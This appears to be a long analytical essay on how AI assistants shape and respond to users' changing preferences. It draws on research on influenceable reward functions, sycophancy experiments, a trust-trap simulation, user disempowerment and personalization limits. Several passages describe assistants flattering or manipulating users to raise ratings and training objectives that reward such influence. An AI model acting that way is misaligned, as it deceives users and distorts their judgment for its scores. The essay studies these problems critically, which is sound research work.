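Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapted the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a system that acts in steps and collects a reward at each one. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Theirs has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as which stories are in the news.
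- Θ (theta) is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how she judges what the AI does, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it moves the world from s to s′.

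T includes the AI's influence, because the person's next state depends on what the AI does. We add up the scores over H steps.

Since R depends on θ, the same woman can score the same briefing differently in March and in May. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of her reward functions to use.

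### Ten briefings, scored three ways

Suppose the bus driver can be in two states, one in which she wants variety and one in which she wants flattery. Each morning the assistant sends a varied briefing, a flattering one or nothing. If it flatters her, she will want flattery the next morning. Otherwise she will want variety. Her scores are:

| | Varied briefing | Flattering briefing | No briefing |
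|---|---|---|---|
| When she wants variety | 6 | −10 | 0 |
| When she wants flattery | −10 | 10 | 0 |

She starts out wanting variety, and we add up her scores over ten days. If every briefing is varied, her wants never change and the total is 60 whichever version of her does the scoring. If every briefing is flattering, the total depends on who scores it:

| Whose wants do the scoring | Varied every day | Flattering every day | Better policy |
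|---|---|---|---|
| Her original wants | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × −10 = −100 | Varied |
| Her wants at each moment | 10 × 6 = 60 | −10 + (9 × 10) = 80 | Flattering |
| Her final wants | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Flattering |

Scoring by what she wants at each moment favors flattery, though it sounds fair because she is the one reading the briefing that day. The first morning is unpleasant, but the assistant scores 10 on each of the nine that follow. Scoring by her final wants is worse, because it ignores the unpleasant first morning and would favor flattery even if there were only one briefing.

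Developers already use objectives much like these. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommendation system to maximize clicks over time amounts to scoring its results by what users want at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies is closer to using their final wants, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

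A developer might try to remove the incentive by shortening the system's planning horizon. In the example, scoring by what she wants at each moment gives both policies 30 points after five days, and flattery takes the lead only on the sixth. But a system that plans only one day ahead will still flatter a user who already wants flattery. It may also choose clickbait, which gets attention today but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid that.

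### Why her original wants aren't enough

Scoring by her original wants gave the sensible answer only because she started out wanting something sensible. If she had arrived from another app already wanting flattery, the same rule would favor flattering her every day. Even if a vacation without briefings restored her taste for variety, the rule would favor flattering her until she lost it again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

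Serving someone's original wants can also change those wants. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man who wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. If the assistant goes by his original wants, it should keep him writing anyway.

The scores can't show whether a change is good. A man hates his first piano lesson, comes to love playing, and can no longer sit through a whole evening of television. His scores for television and piano could match the bus driver's for the varied and flattering briefings, yet few of us would blame a friend who talked him into that first lesson.

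Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives. Several measure the AI's influence by comparing the person's preferences with those they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Those hypothetical preferences are hard to know for someone who has used an assistant every day for years.

| Objective | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores by the wants she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
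| Constrained real-time | Scores by her wants at each moment, but allows only policies that leave her wants developing as they would have without the AI | Blocks a tutor who gets a student to enjoy algebra |
| Myopic | Scores only the next step | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Scores by one set of wants that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment, and serving those wants may still change them |
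| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible version of her likes at least as much as inaction, then picks one that can't be made better for one version without being worse for another | May allow nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD is the most careful of these, but its caution would leave the bus driver with no briefings. When she wants variety, she prefers a mixture of briefings to none only if it includes at least five varied briefings for every three flattering ones. When she wants flattery, she accepts a mixture only if at least half of it is flattering. No mixture meets both conditions.

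### Learning, manipulation and chosen change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule which so often ends in inaction is little use, because influence is a normal part of how people come to want things. Their framework treats a person's preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals to her identity and values. It tracks her beliefs separately, and distinguishes what the AI does from how the interface presents it. A system would then try to improve her well-being within five limits:

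1. It doesn't set her short-term wants persistently against her goals and values.
2. When she looks back, she doesn't wish it had acted differently.
3. It doesn't change her wants too much or too quickly compared with a suitable baseline, which for a student might be the effect of a human tutor.
4. It doesn't add to the factual errors on which her wants depend.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

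The flattering briefings pass the second test because by the tenth day she is glad to have had them, which is the same problem that arose with final wants. They probably fail the fourth if they lead her to think most people agree with her, and the first if she still values being well informed. The piano lessons seem to pass all five. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment and set no values for the limits, so a developer couldn't use the framework to decide how much influence is too much. But it is still useful to ask whether a product stays within each of the five limits.

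They also concede that leaving people alone is a bad baseline when their current path involves addiction or discrimination. It is a bad baseline for the cleaner's low expectations too.

Some changes in preference are easy to accept. The bus driver may read a good argument for bus lanes and change her mind, or realize after a few questions about her week that she misses driving the night route. A man who finds vegetables boring may ask his assistant to help him like them. He has chosen the change in advance and can give up if he still dislikes them.

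Manipulation usually depends on the person not knowing about it. The assistant could tell the bus driver, "I included this article because it disagrees with what you said on Tuesday," and she might read it with more interest. It could hardly tell her, "I included this one because you rate me higher when I praise you." A fair test, then, is whether she would still accept the influence if the assistant explained it. The test is imperfect because people sometimes accept things that are bad for them. It also works less well for dependence, since a user may know that he has stopped making decisions without the assistant and still feel unable to go back.

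Conversations with an AI can change what people believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites work by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If the AI's evidence was accurate, those people learned something. An AI that used the same skill to convince them of a new conspiracy theory might get similar ratings.

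### Holding people to their past selves

An assistant can also do harm by keeping someone's wants from changing. Suppose a woman tells her assistant a month after her divorce that she doesn't want to hear about dating. Three years later, it is still leaving singles' hikes out of her weekend suggestions. She might enjoy one, but she never sees them and has forgotten the instruction, so she has no reason to cancel it.

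Tomašev and his coauthors, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this problem. In their simulations, each of 1,000 people has a personal assistant. A person's values, V, move toward E, the values that suit current conditions, at a rate w. The assistant keeps a record, M, of the person's values, updates it at a rate λ, and pulls the person back toward it with strength α. For one person in a world that changes at a steady pace, the model gives:

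how far behind the person's values are, in time steps = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, she would be 20 steps behind. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, she would be 24 steps behind. In the simulations, people recovered more slowly from sudden changes when the pull was stronger. After an extreme change, people whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted but kept using the assistants.

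Tomašev and colleagues call this last pattern a *trust trap*. In the model, people judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they don't notice when they have both fallen behind. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding disagreements. With the default settings, a person whose values differ from the assistant's record by 0.5 uses it 29% of the time. If sycophancy hides four-fifths of that gap's effect, the same person uses it 78% of the time.

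These results come from equations, not from studies of real users, and the main one follows fairly directly from the assumption that assistants pull people toward their old values. The model also assumes that society is moving in the right direction, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. If a country is losing its respect for human rights, people may be better off with an assistant that reminds them what they used to believe.

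The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person making a decision should give some weight to her past, present and expected future values. The divorced woman's assistant gives all the weight to what she wanted three years ago. It could instead date her instructions and ask after about six months whether she still wants them. It should ask sooner if an instruction hides things from her, since she is then less likely to think of changing it.

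The accountant's rule against gambling is different, because he made it expecting to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If she has simply reconsidered, the assistant can follow whatever conditions they agreed on for lifting the rule. But if it spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, it is partly responsible for her new request. It should tell her so, and correct anything too reassuring it told her, before it treats the request as evidence that she has reconsidered.

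### Do people prefer the flatterer?

The best evidence on flattery comes from a project about personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. The longer version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

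The researchers first tested eleven AI models, including GPT-4o, on more than 11,000 prompts. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

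In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel like these and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the AI either to affirm them or not to. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

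| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, AI or human adviser | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

*Each figure compares people who got the flattering reply with people who got the critical one.*

People preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the first and third experiments were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but the flattery affected them just as much, so labeling advice as AI-written probably won't protect anyone.

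Each of Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. The participants were all in the United States, and right after a single conversation they reported what they intended to do. The experiments therefore show that flattery can change someone's view of one quarrel, but not that months of it would change what that person wants from an assistant. Newer models may also flatter less than GPT-4o did, though people will probably still like being praised.

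The ratings are the most worrying result for developers. Participants who had just become surer that they were right then rated the replies that had persuaded them. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings is scoring the assistant by what users want after it has influenced them.

### Users who hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and grade the conversations. They assessed the risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for her, or take over actions that should express her own values.

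Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked the assistant what to say to a partner at every turn and apparently sent its words unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me."

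In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that the user had already acted against her own values, but still above average when it showed that she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. On 360 invented prompts that could lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, the model's scores overall neither favored nor discouraged replies that did so. This result is better than raw ratings would suggest, but training with the model wouldn't fix the problem.

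These figures are rough because the AI graders sometimes made mistakes and single conversations can't show what users did next. The team mostly measured the potential for harm. Regret usually goes unrecorded because few people return to a chatbot to complain about earlier advice.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as bad in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and people who use GPS lose nothing important by never learning to navigate by the stars. A man who speaks little English can have his assistant write every letter to his landlord and remain in charge, because he knows what he wants the letters to achieve. It would be more worrying if he came to rely on the assistant to tell him what he wants to say to his wife.

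### "I need you on my side"

Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding for a fishing trip, and she has stopped speaking to him. He tells his assistant, "Stop playing devil's advocate. I need you on my side." The assistant should serve much of this preference. It can be warm, stop raising objections he has already heard, and help him work out what to say to her. But it shouldn't tell him that skipping the wedding was fine if everything he has described suggests otherwise.

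The assistant doesn't have to volunteer a verdict, especially as it has heard only his side. But if it keeps quiet, he may think it agrees. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, and that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person. So the assistant should say once, briefly, how the day may have looked to his sister. If he then says he doesn't want its opinion, it can respect that, as long as it doesn't let him think it agrees.

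Many requests for agreement need no such care. A nervous speaker wants encouragement before a toast, a debater wants the best case for her side, and a novelist wants no criticism until the draft is finished. They know what they are asking for, and the assistant can provide it without saying anything it has reason to think false. But if the man asks it to confirm a factual error, such as that the wedding invitation said Sunday when it said Saturday, the assistant should tell him the correct day.

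If the user asks for more agreement in his first week, he is describing how he likes people to talk to him, but the same request is weaker evidence of what he would otherwise want if the assistant has spent a year praising him a little more each month. In that case, the assistant could propose a few weeks of franker replies and let him compare. This wouldn't work for the bus driver in the example, who always wants whatever she got the day before, but real people usually remember what they liked about the other style.

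Her assistant should go back to sending the range of views she asked for and tell her why the briefings had drifted. If she then says she prefers the flattering ones, it can keep the friendly tone and choose more stories she enjoys, but it should still include the news that she was wrong about the bus lanes.

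## Differences of taste that an assistant should accept

Most of what users want falls under none of the exclusions. A retired man who wants a timetable for counting blades of grass isn't trying to hurt anyone, control anyone else's life or make the best of bad options. He knows what he is doing, and no assistant talked him into it. The same is true of most people who like short answers, early flights or very hot curry.

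The tastes an assistant should accept concern the user's own life, don't treat anybody as worth less than anybody else, and don't rest on a mistake that more facts would correct. When all of this is true, nobody is better placed than the user to say what she should have. If she likes jazz, a friend who hates it can't correct her, because he knows nothing about it that she doesn't. He also has no grounds for complaint, because she isn't asking him to listen.

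This description shouldn't be applied too literally. Wanting a window seat is a taste even though it leaves someone else with the aisle, because the user wants the view and has no wish about the other passenger. The woman on the $120 allowance may be making no factual error about her marriage, but her preference isn't just a taste, because her belief that she shouldn't have more ranks her below her husband. The wish of the nurse who can't stop gambling isn't a taste either, because she wants to be rid of it, and people are at least content to have their tastes.

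### Nobody is the average user

Developers usually train a model on ratings from many people, combined into a single score. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this produces a model for an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on the combined ratings gives everyone direct answers.

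The problem gets worse with more such choices. If users split 60 to 40 on directness, formality and level of detail, and the three splits are independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of them are in the majority every time. With ten such choices, the figure is 0.6%. A compromise can suit nobody, such as a 500-word answer when half of users want 100 words and half want 900.

Gârbacea points out that the raters behind this average are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one. A user in Lagos who gets the standard model is therefore already getting someone else's taste.

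One objection to personalization is that hundreds of millions of people seem happy with the standard models. Gârbacea answers that they have nothing to compare them with, and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. That is fair, but her evidence for the benefits of personalization is weaker than her case against averaging. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that tests things like predicting how a person would rate a product or title an email, and a model can do that well without helping the person much.

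She would let users set style, tone, length, format and technical level. Facts, safety-critical information and protection for third parties would stay the same for everyone. She would personalize answers on political and other sensitive topics only if users can see and control what the system is doing.

### A rude assistant and a racist one

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that a user may reasonably want a rude or sarcastic assistant, but that letting people create a racist or extremist one risks serious harm to others.

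Consent explains much of the difference. Suppose a home cook asks his assistant to review his soups as cruelly as a television chef would. He is the only target, he finds it funny, and he can stop it whenever he likes. In Chang's terms, he has waived a protection that was his to waive. He can't waive it for other people, such as those a racist assistant would insult or the butcher his assistant emails for him.

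The hard case is a man who wants racist jokes that only he will read. Kirk and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to a view strengthens it, and they point to research on misogynist forums and white power groups. But members of those groups encourage each other, so the research is weaker evidence about a man using an assistant alone. There are better reasons to decline. The assistant may also answer his email or sort his job applicants, and a stored preference for contempt could affect how it treats those people. The company would also be offering contempt for some of its own customers as a setting. These reasons justify declining to adopt a persona that tells racist jokes, but not refusing to explain a racist joke to someone writing about the history of vaudeville.

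### Adjusting for what offends one person

A good deal of language falls between rude and racist, and people differ over how much of it they can stand. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested whether developers can adjust a model to one person's sensitivities without retraining it. They used a dataset called PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. An automatic classifier scored each reply in six categories, such as insult, profanity and threat. They then calculated each person's sensitivity in each category:

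sensitivity = Σ (dislike × toxicity score) / Σ dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating/100

Suppose a woman rates two replies, one with an insult score of 0.1 and the other with 0.5. If she gives them 80 and 20, her dislikes are 0.2 and 0.8, and her sensitivity to insults is 0.42. If she reverses the ratings, her sensitivity is 0.18. But someone who sees only replies scoring 0.5 gets a sensitivity of 0.5 even if she rates them all at 90. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that a profile may reflect what a person happened to see as much as what bothers her.

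They tried seven methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 200 prompts and three runs of each method. They measured how far each new reply's toxicity scores were from those of the reply the user had liked best.

| Method | Reduction in error | Aimed at the user's own sensitivities? |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions and examples to the prompt | 47.4% | Little |
| Shift the model's internal activity | 34.6% | More |
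| Penalize next words that a classifier rates as toxic | 33.6% | More |
| Choose among finished replies, treating the categories separately | 31.2% | More |
| Steer toward a polite version and away from a toxic one | 28.9% | Little |
| Choose among finished replies, allowing for overlap between categories | 28.5% | More |
| Have another model rewrite the prompt | 28.4% | Little |

The method that reduced the average error most worked partly by making the language milder for everyone, and it also did worst on a test of general knowledge. A user who enjoys coarse language could therefore get a more polite assistant even though the average error fell. Not every group benefited, as rewriting the prompt increased the error for mixed-race users, though some groups were small.

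A further problem is that adjusting for a user's sensitivities can change what the user learns, as well as how politely the model puts it. In one of their examples, the unadjusted model was asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion and dwelt on wars and conflict. For a user sensitive to attacks on people's identity, one method steered the model toward compassion and tolerance, which reduced the error by 94.5%. Okite and colleagues' remedy would help here too, because a model that settles the content first and adjusts the tone afterward is less likely to let a user's sensitivities affect which facts it presents.

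### Partisan news and dark fiction

Kirk and colleagues suggest that assistants may express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values. This would rule out fascism but allow for most ordinary political disagreement. An assistant could therefore agree when a retired teacher asks for her news from a conservative point of view.

If a conservative teacher asks for news from her own viewpoint, the assistant can begin her summary of the city budget with the tax increase, and begin her progressive neighbor's with the cuts to bus service. It should give both of them the same figure for the deficit and tell them when a story their side liked turns out to be false. The teacher asked for a viewpoint and knows she is getting one, unlike the bus driver, who got flattery when he asked for a range of views.

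Kirk and colleagues also mention that a developer could require several viewpoints on contested questions, such as whether to legalize cannabis. In the teacher's daily news, this requirement would probably be more irritating than useful. The assistant could instead label the slant and offer the other side's best article. If she asks how to vote on a ballot measure, it should give her the main arguments on both sides, because her vote affects other people.

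Requests for dark fiction are easier to accept than they may first seem. A novelist may want a torturer who narrates his own crimes with charm, or a bigot whose speeches are persuasive enough to show why people follow him. Depicting contempt is different from expressing it, and a novel whose villains are all feeble may teach readers less about real ones. Most readers of violent novels want suspense, fear or understanding. Some philosophers think enjoying cruelty is bad for a person even if nobody gets hurt, but an assistant has no good way to identify the few who read for that reason.

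Fiction can still harm real people. If a student asks for a scene in which his classmates torture a girl with the same name, braces and bus route as someone at his school, the assistant should suspect that he means her to see it. A working recipe for nerve gas is just as dangerous when a fictional character recites it, and sexual material about children is off limits in any genre.

### Can an aim be worthless?

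The man who counts grass first appeared in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Bruckner (2016) recounts in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that the man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but enjoys only counting grass. Rawls proposed that people generally prefer activities that use more of their abilities, and he invented the man as an exception. He concluded that counting grass was good for this man. Later philosophers have mostly used the example to argue the opposite.

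Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, supposes that the man could make great progress in a useful branch of mathematics, knows this, and still prefers his lawns. If a person's good is whatever he would want when fully informed, the lawns could be better for him, and Parfit suggests that we may be unable to accept this. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already held that what is good for someone is what he would desire if his desires were "in harmony with reason." This is the stricter notion of rationality that Gabriel set aside, and Kant and Sen also held versions of it. Under this notion, an aim itself can be irrational, as can the way someone pursues it.

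Parfit's version is persuasive partly because other people would benefit from the mathematics. If the man's alternative were instead composing chess problems that nobody would ever see, it would be much less obvious that he loses anything by counting grass.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the man by distinguishing how well a life goes for the person living it from how excellent it is. A life spent on lawns may lack excellence, but keeping the man from his lawns would probably harm him. Heathwood imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one happily listening to the piped-in music and the other to a Mozart concerto on his headphones. If they want and enjoy their music equally, Heathwood sees no reason to think the twin listening to Mozart is better off, even if his music is better.

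Bruckner takes a position between these. He thinks satisfying a desire is good for someone only if that person could explain its appeal in terms that people who don't share it can follow. The man might say that counting is soothing, like walking on a beach, or that he has come to notice how much the blades differ. Bruckner applies the same test to ordinary pleasures, so if a woman watches the sunset every evening and can say only that she was brought up to do it, he concludes that watching it does her no good.

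This test is appealing for strange desires but probably too strict for familiar ones. Plenty of people can't say why they like a piece of music, and it would be odd to conclude that they get nothing out of it. A skeptic could also object that explaining an aim doesn't make it worthwhile. Bruckner answers that anyone who starts by assuming that counting grass is worthless has left nothing to argue about.

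A company doesn't need to settle this dispute to build an assistant. Even the philosophers who think reason can judge aims don't agree on a list to enforce. Gabriel notes that Joseph Raz allowed a wide variety of aims, while Kant thought reason leads everyone to much the same ones. If the man said that he hated counting and couldn't stop, he would be in the nurse's position and would need a different kind of help.

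Otherwise, an assistant could help him plan the counting as well as print a timetable. If his lawn has a million blades and he counts one a second for four hours a day, he will need about 70 days, and new grass will grow where he has already counted. The assistant could suggest dividing the lawn into squares with string and counting the blades in a few squares each summer.

### Who pays for expensive tastes

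Some tastes cost much more to satisfy than others. Ronald Dworkin asked whether a society that wanted everyone to be equally well off should give extra money to a man who deliberately acquires expensive tastes. He thought it shouldn't, because other people would have to make do with less. G. A. Cohen replied that someone who never chose his expensive taste may be owed help for his bad luck. They were arguing about who should pay, and neither thought it was wrong to like champagne. When a user spends her own money, that question doesn't arise, and the assistant should find her the champagne she wants. Cost can still matter to the user herself, since, as Heathwood notes, someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets may be better off without a taste for the symphony. An assistant that knows a user's budget therefore has some reason not to keep showing her business-class seats.

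### Cruelty toward an AI model

A man spends an hour every night telling his assistant that it is worthless and ordering it to beg. He is neither angry about a mistake nor writing a story. If AI models can suffer, his preference is malicious in the ordinary sense, and if they can't, he resembles J. J. C. Smart's deluded sadist, who enjoys torments that aren't happening.

In October 2026, Anthropic banned needless and sustained cruelty toward its models, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. The company said the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). Frustration, criticism, disagreement and legitimate testing remain acceptable (Sood, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, 2026). Dark creative themes are also exempt.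 The main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. If he is right, the nightly insults harm no one. In remarks that TechSpot reported in December 2026, he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous," saying that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters would be very hard to control.

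His second argument is about how companies train models, so it doesn't count directly against a rule for users. A company could end abusive conversations without teaching the model anything about its own interests. The first argument would be reason enough to reject the rule if we could be sure it was right. As long as we can't, the rule is easy to defend because it takes so little from users. The man loses an hour of entertainment that serves no further purpose, and he can get much the same thing from a video game. Anthropic would find it harder to justify a broader rule, such as one that stopped people from swearing at Claude when it deletes their spreadsheet, because that would restrict millions of users to protect a being that may not exist.

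### When millions of people share a taste

A taste that is harmless in one person may do harm when millions share it. If assistants choose and interpret the news to suit each user, citizens may have fewer facts in common to argue from. Kirk and colleagues warn of echo chambers, and Gârbacea thinks assistants could create stronger ones than social media does, because assistants also summarize and explain what they find.

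So far, the evidence about assistants shows narrowing more clearly than polarization. For example, Wang and colleagues found omissions in personalized advice, but those omissions don't show whether users come to dislike their opponents more.

Two social media experiments fit the idea that a preference for like-minded sources is less harmful than a preference for posts hostile to political opponents. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that cutting what about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third for three months had no measurable effect on polarization. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* that showing X users fewer posts hostile to their political opponents made them feel slightly warmer toward those opponents within ten days, and showing them more had the opposite effect. The platforms and elections differed,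 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Giving everybody the same assistant can also narrow a country's range of opinion. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

The mere fact that a taste leaves someone worse off doesn't count against it either. Kaplow and Shavell observe that nearly any taste advantages some people over others. If a million users switch from coffee to tea, coffee growers earn less. A rule against tastes that leave someone worse off would exclude practically all of them. The growers had no right to keep those customers, but residents of a flooding town do have a claim to accurate news about the levee, whatever their neighbors like to read.

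The teacher's interest in conservative news counts, unlike the enjoyment of the thousand people who wanted to send jeering messages. Refusing her would take away something she values and barely change public debate. Gârbacea proposes that systems satisfy people's preferences while keeping some variety in what they see, and notes that many people would rather not be in a bubble. The assistant could ask the teacher once whether she would like a good article from the other side every Sunday. The company can also make a mixed selection of news the default for people who never state a preference, which will affect far more readers than anything the assistant says to her.

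## Who sets the limits and what AI companies now do

If a secretary refuses to type the cruel message to a former colleague, the man with the grudge can look for another typist. But if a company with a billion users trains its assistant to refuse, everyone with a similar request gets the same answer, including people whose reasons the company misjudged.

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who asks which preferences a model should serve is also asking whose preferences it should serve. Very few people may have shaped the answer. According to Kirk and colleagues, five contractors supplied half of the human feedback for one early language model, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker," but the workers had less power than the phrase suggests, because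 they often followed detailed guidelines that a few developers had written.

### Law, then company, then user

In their 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues divide the power to set limits into three tiers:

1. Tier One contains fixed restrictions on output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that supplies the model must enforce them.
2. Tier Two contains rules that a company chooses to add. It may be the company that supplies the model or one that builds an app with it.
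3. Tier Three contains whatever the user wants, within the limits of the first two.

No tier can override a higher one. Suppose the law bans threats, the model's supplier bans insults aimed at private individuals, and a bank's app bans swearing. A customer of the bank can ask for a blunter tone, but no setting will make the app threaten anyone, insult a private individual or swear. The assistant should mostly refuse a Tier One request, but it could answer a Tier Two request with a warning, information or an offer of support, which lets companies enforce their own rules without treating the user like a criminal.

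Kirk and colleagues left open what belongs in each tier beyond content that is already illegal. Most of the hard cases are legal or close to it, so they fall in Tier Two, where a company decides. Britain had difficulty with this middle category. Early versions of its Online Safety Bill had a separate category for content that was "legal but harmful," but the government dropped it for adults after critics said it threatened free speech.

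The law can also be a bad source of fixed limits. In a country that criminalizes gay relationships, Tier One could require an assistant to refuse a gay man advice about a first date, and neither he nor the company could override it. A company could decline to do business there, but then he would have no assistant.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards. How badly the man wants his message would matter much less. The test would be whether people who might send such messages and people who might receive them could agree that a good assistant writes them. On this view, his former colleague has a say even though she isn't a user.

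This approach also explains why the same request can deserve different answers in different products. A debate-practice app should argue one side as forcefully as it can, but a voting guide should not.

Nurses and lawyers have worked out their standards over a long time, and licensing boards punish those who break them. A general-purpose assistant may act as a secretary and something like a counselor on the same day, and no board licenses it for either job. The negotiation also hasn't taken place. If the companies organize it, they will choose whom to invite. People who are used to bad treatment might settle for weak standards, much as the hotel cleaner settled for no vacation.

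People negotiate for what they want, so their preferences will still shape the standards, but these would be preferences about a rule that applies to everyone. The man with the grudge might hesitate to support assistants that write abuse if his former colleague could use one on him.

### User, developer and society

A third answer comes from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and many coauthors, most of them at Google DeepMind. They treat alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one party at another's expense. An assistant that writes the cruel message favors the user over someone else in society, while one that flatters a user to keep him subscribed favors the developer over the user.

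This approach is useful because it treats the developer as a party whose interests might distort the result, whereas Kirk and colleagues assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. But Gabriel and his coauthors give no standard for deciding when an advantage becomes disproportionate, so a developer could accept their whole argument and still conclude that its own advantage is reasonable.

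*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, argues that an AI system can follow its company's goals perfectly and still do harm if those goals are bad, so we have to align institutions as well as models. It calls for both to work from fuller descriptions of what people value, which would distinguish a lasting commitment from a passing urge.

They are surely right about the bus driver's flattering briefings. A rule against flattery won't last long at a company that pays bonuses for high user ratings. But their proposal is a research program, and someone would still have to write the descriptions of what people value. Companies have to decide how their assistants should answer before that work is done.

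### Four requests under three sets of rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized them around five values. The model should do what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations their instructions don't cover.

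Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that under the Spec, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This resembles the three-tier framework, except that the top tier is OpenAI's own rules. Laws matter in that tier because OpenAI tells its models to obey them.

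The OpenAI examples below come from the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and says they are similar in philosophy and in practice, with basically the same order of authority.

The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, and Google's guidelines for its Gemini app as they stood in 2025.

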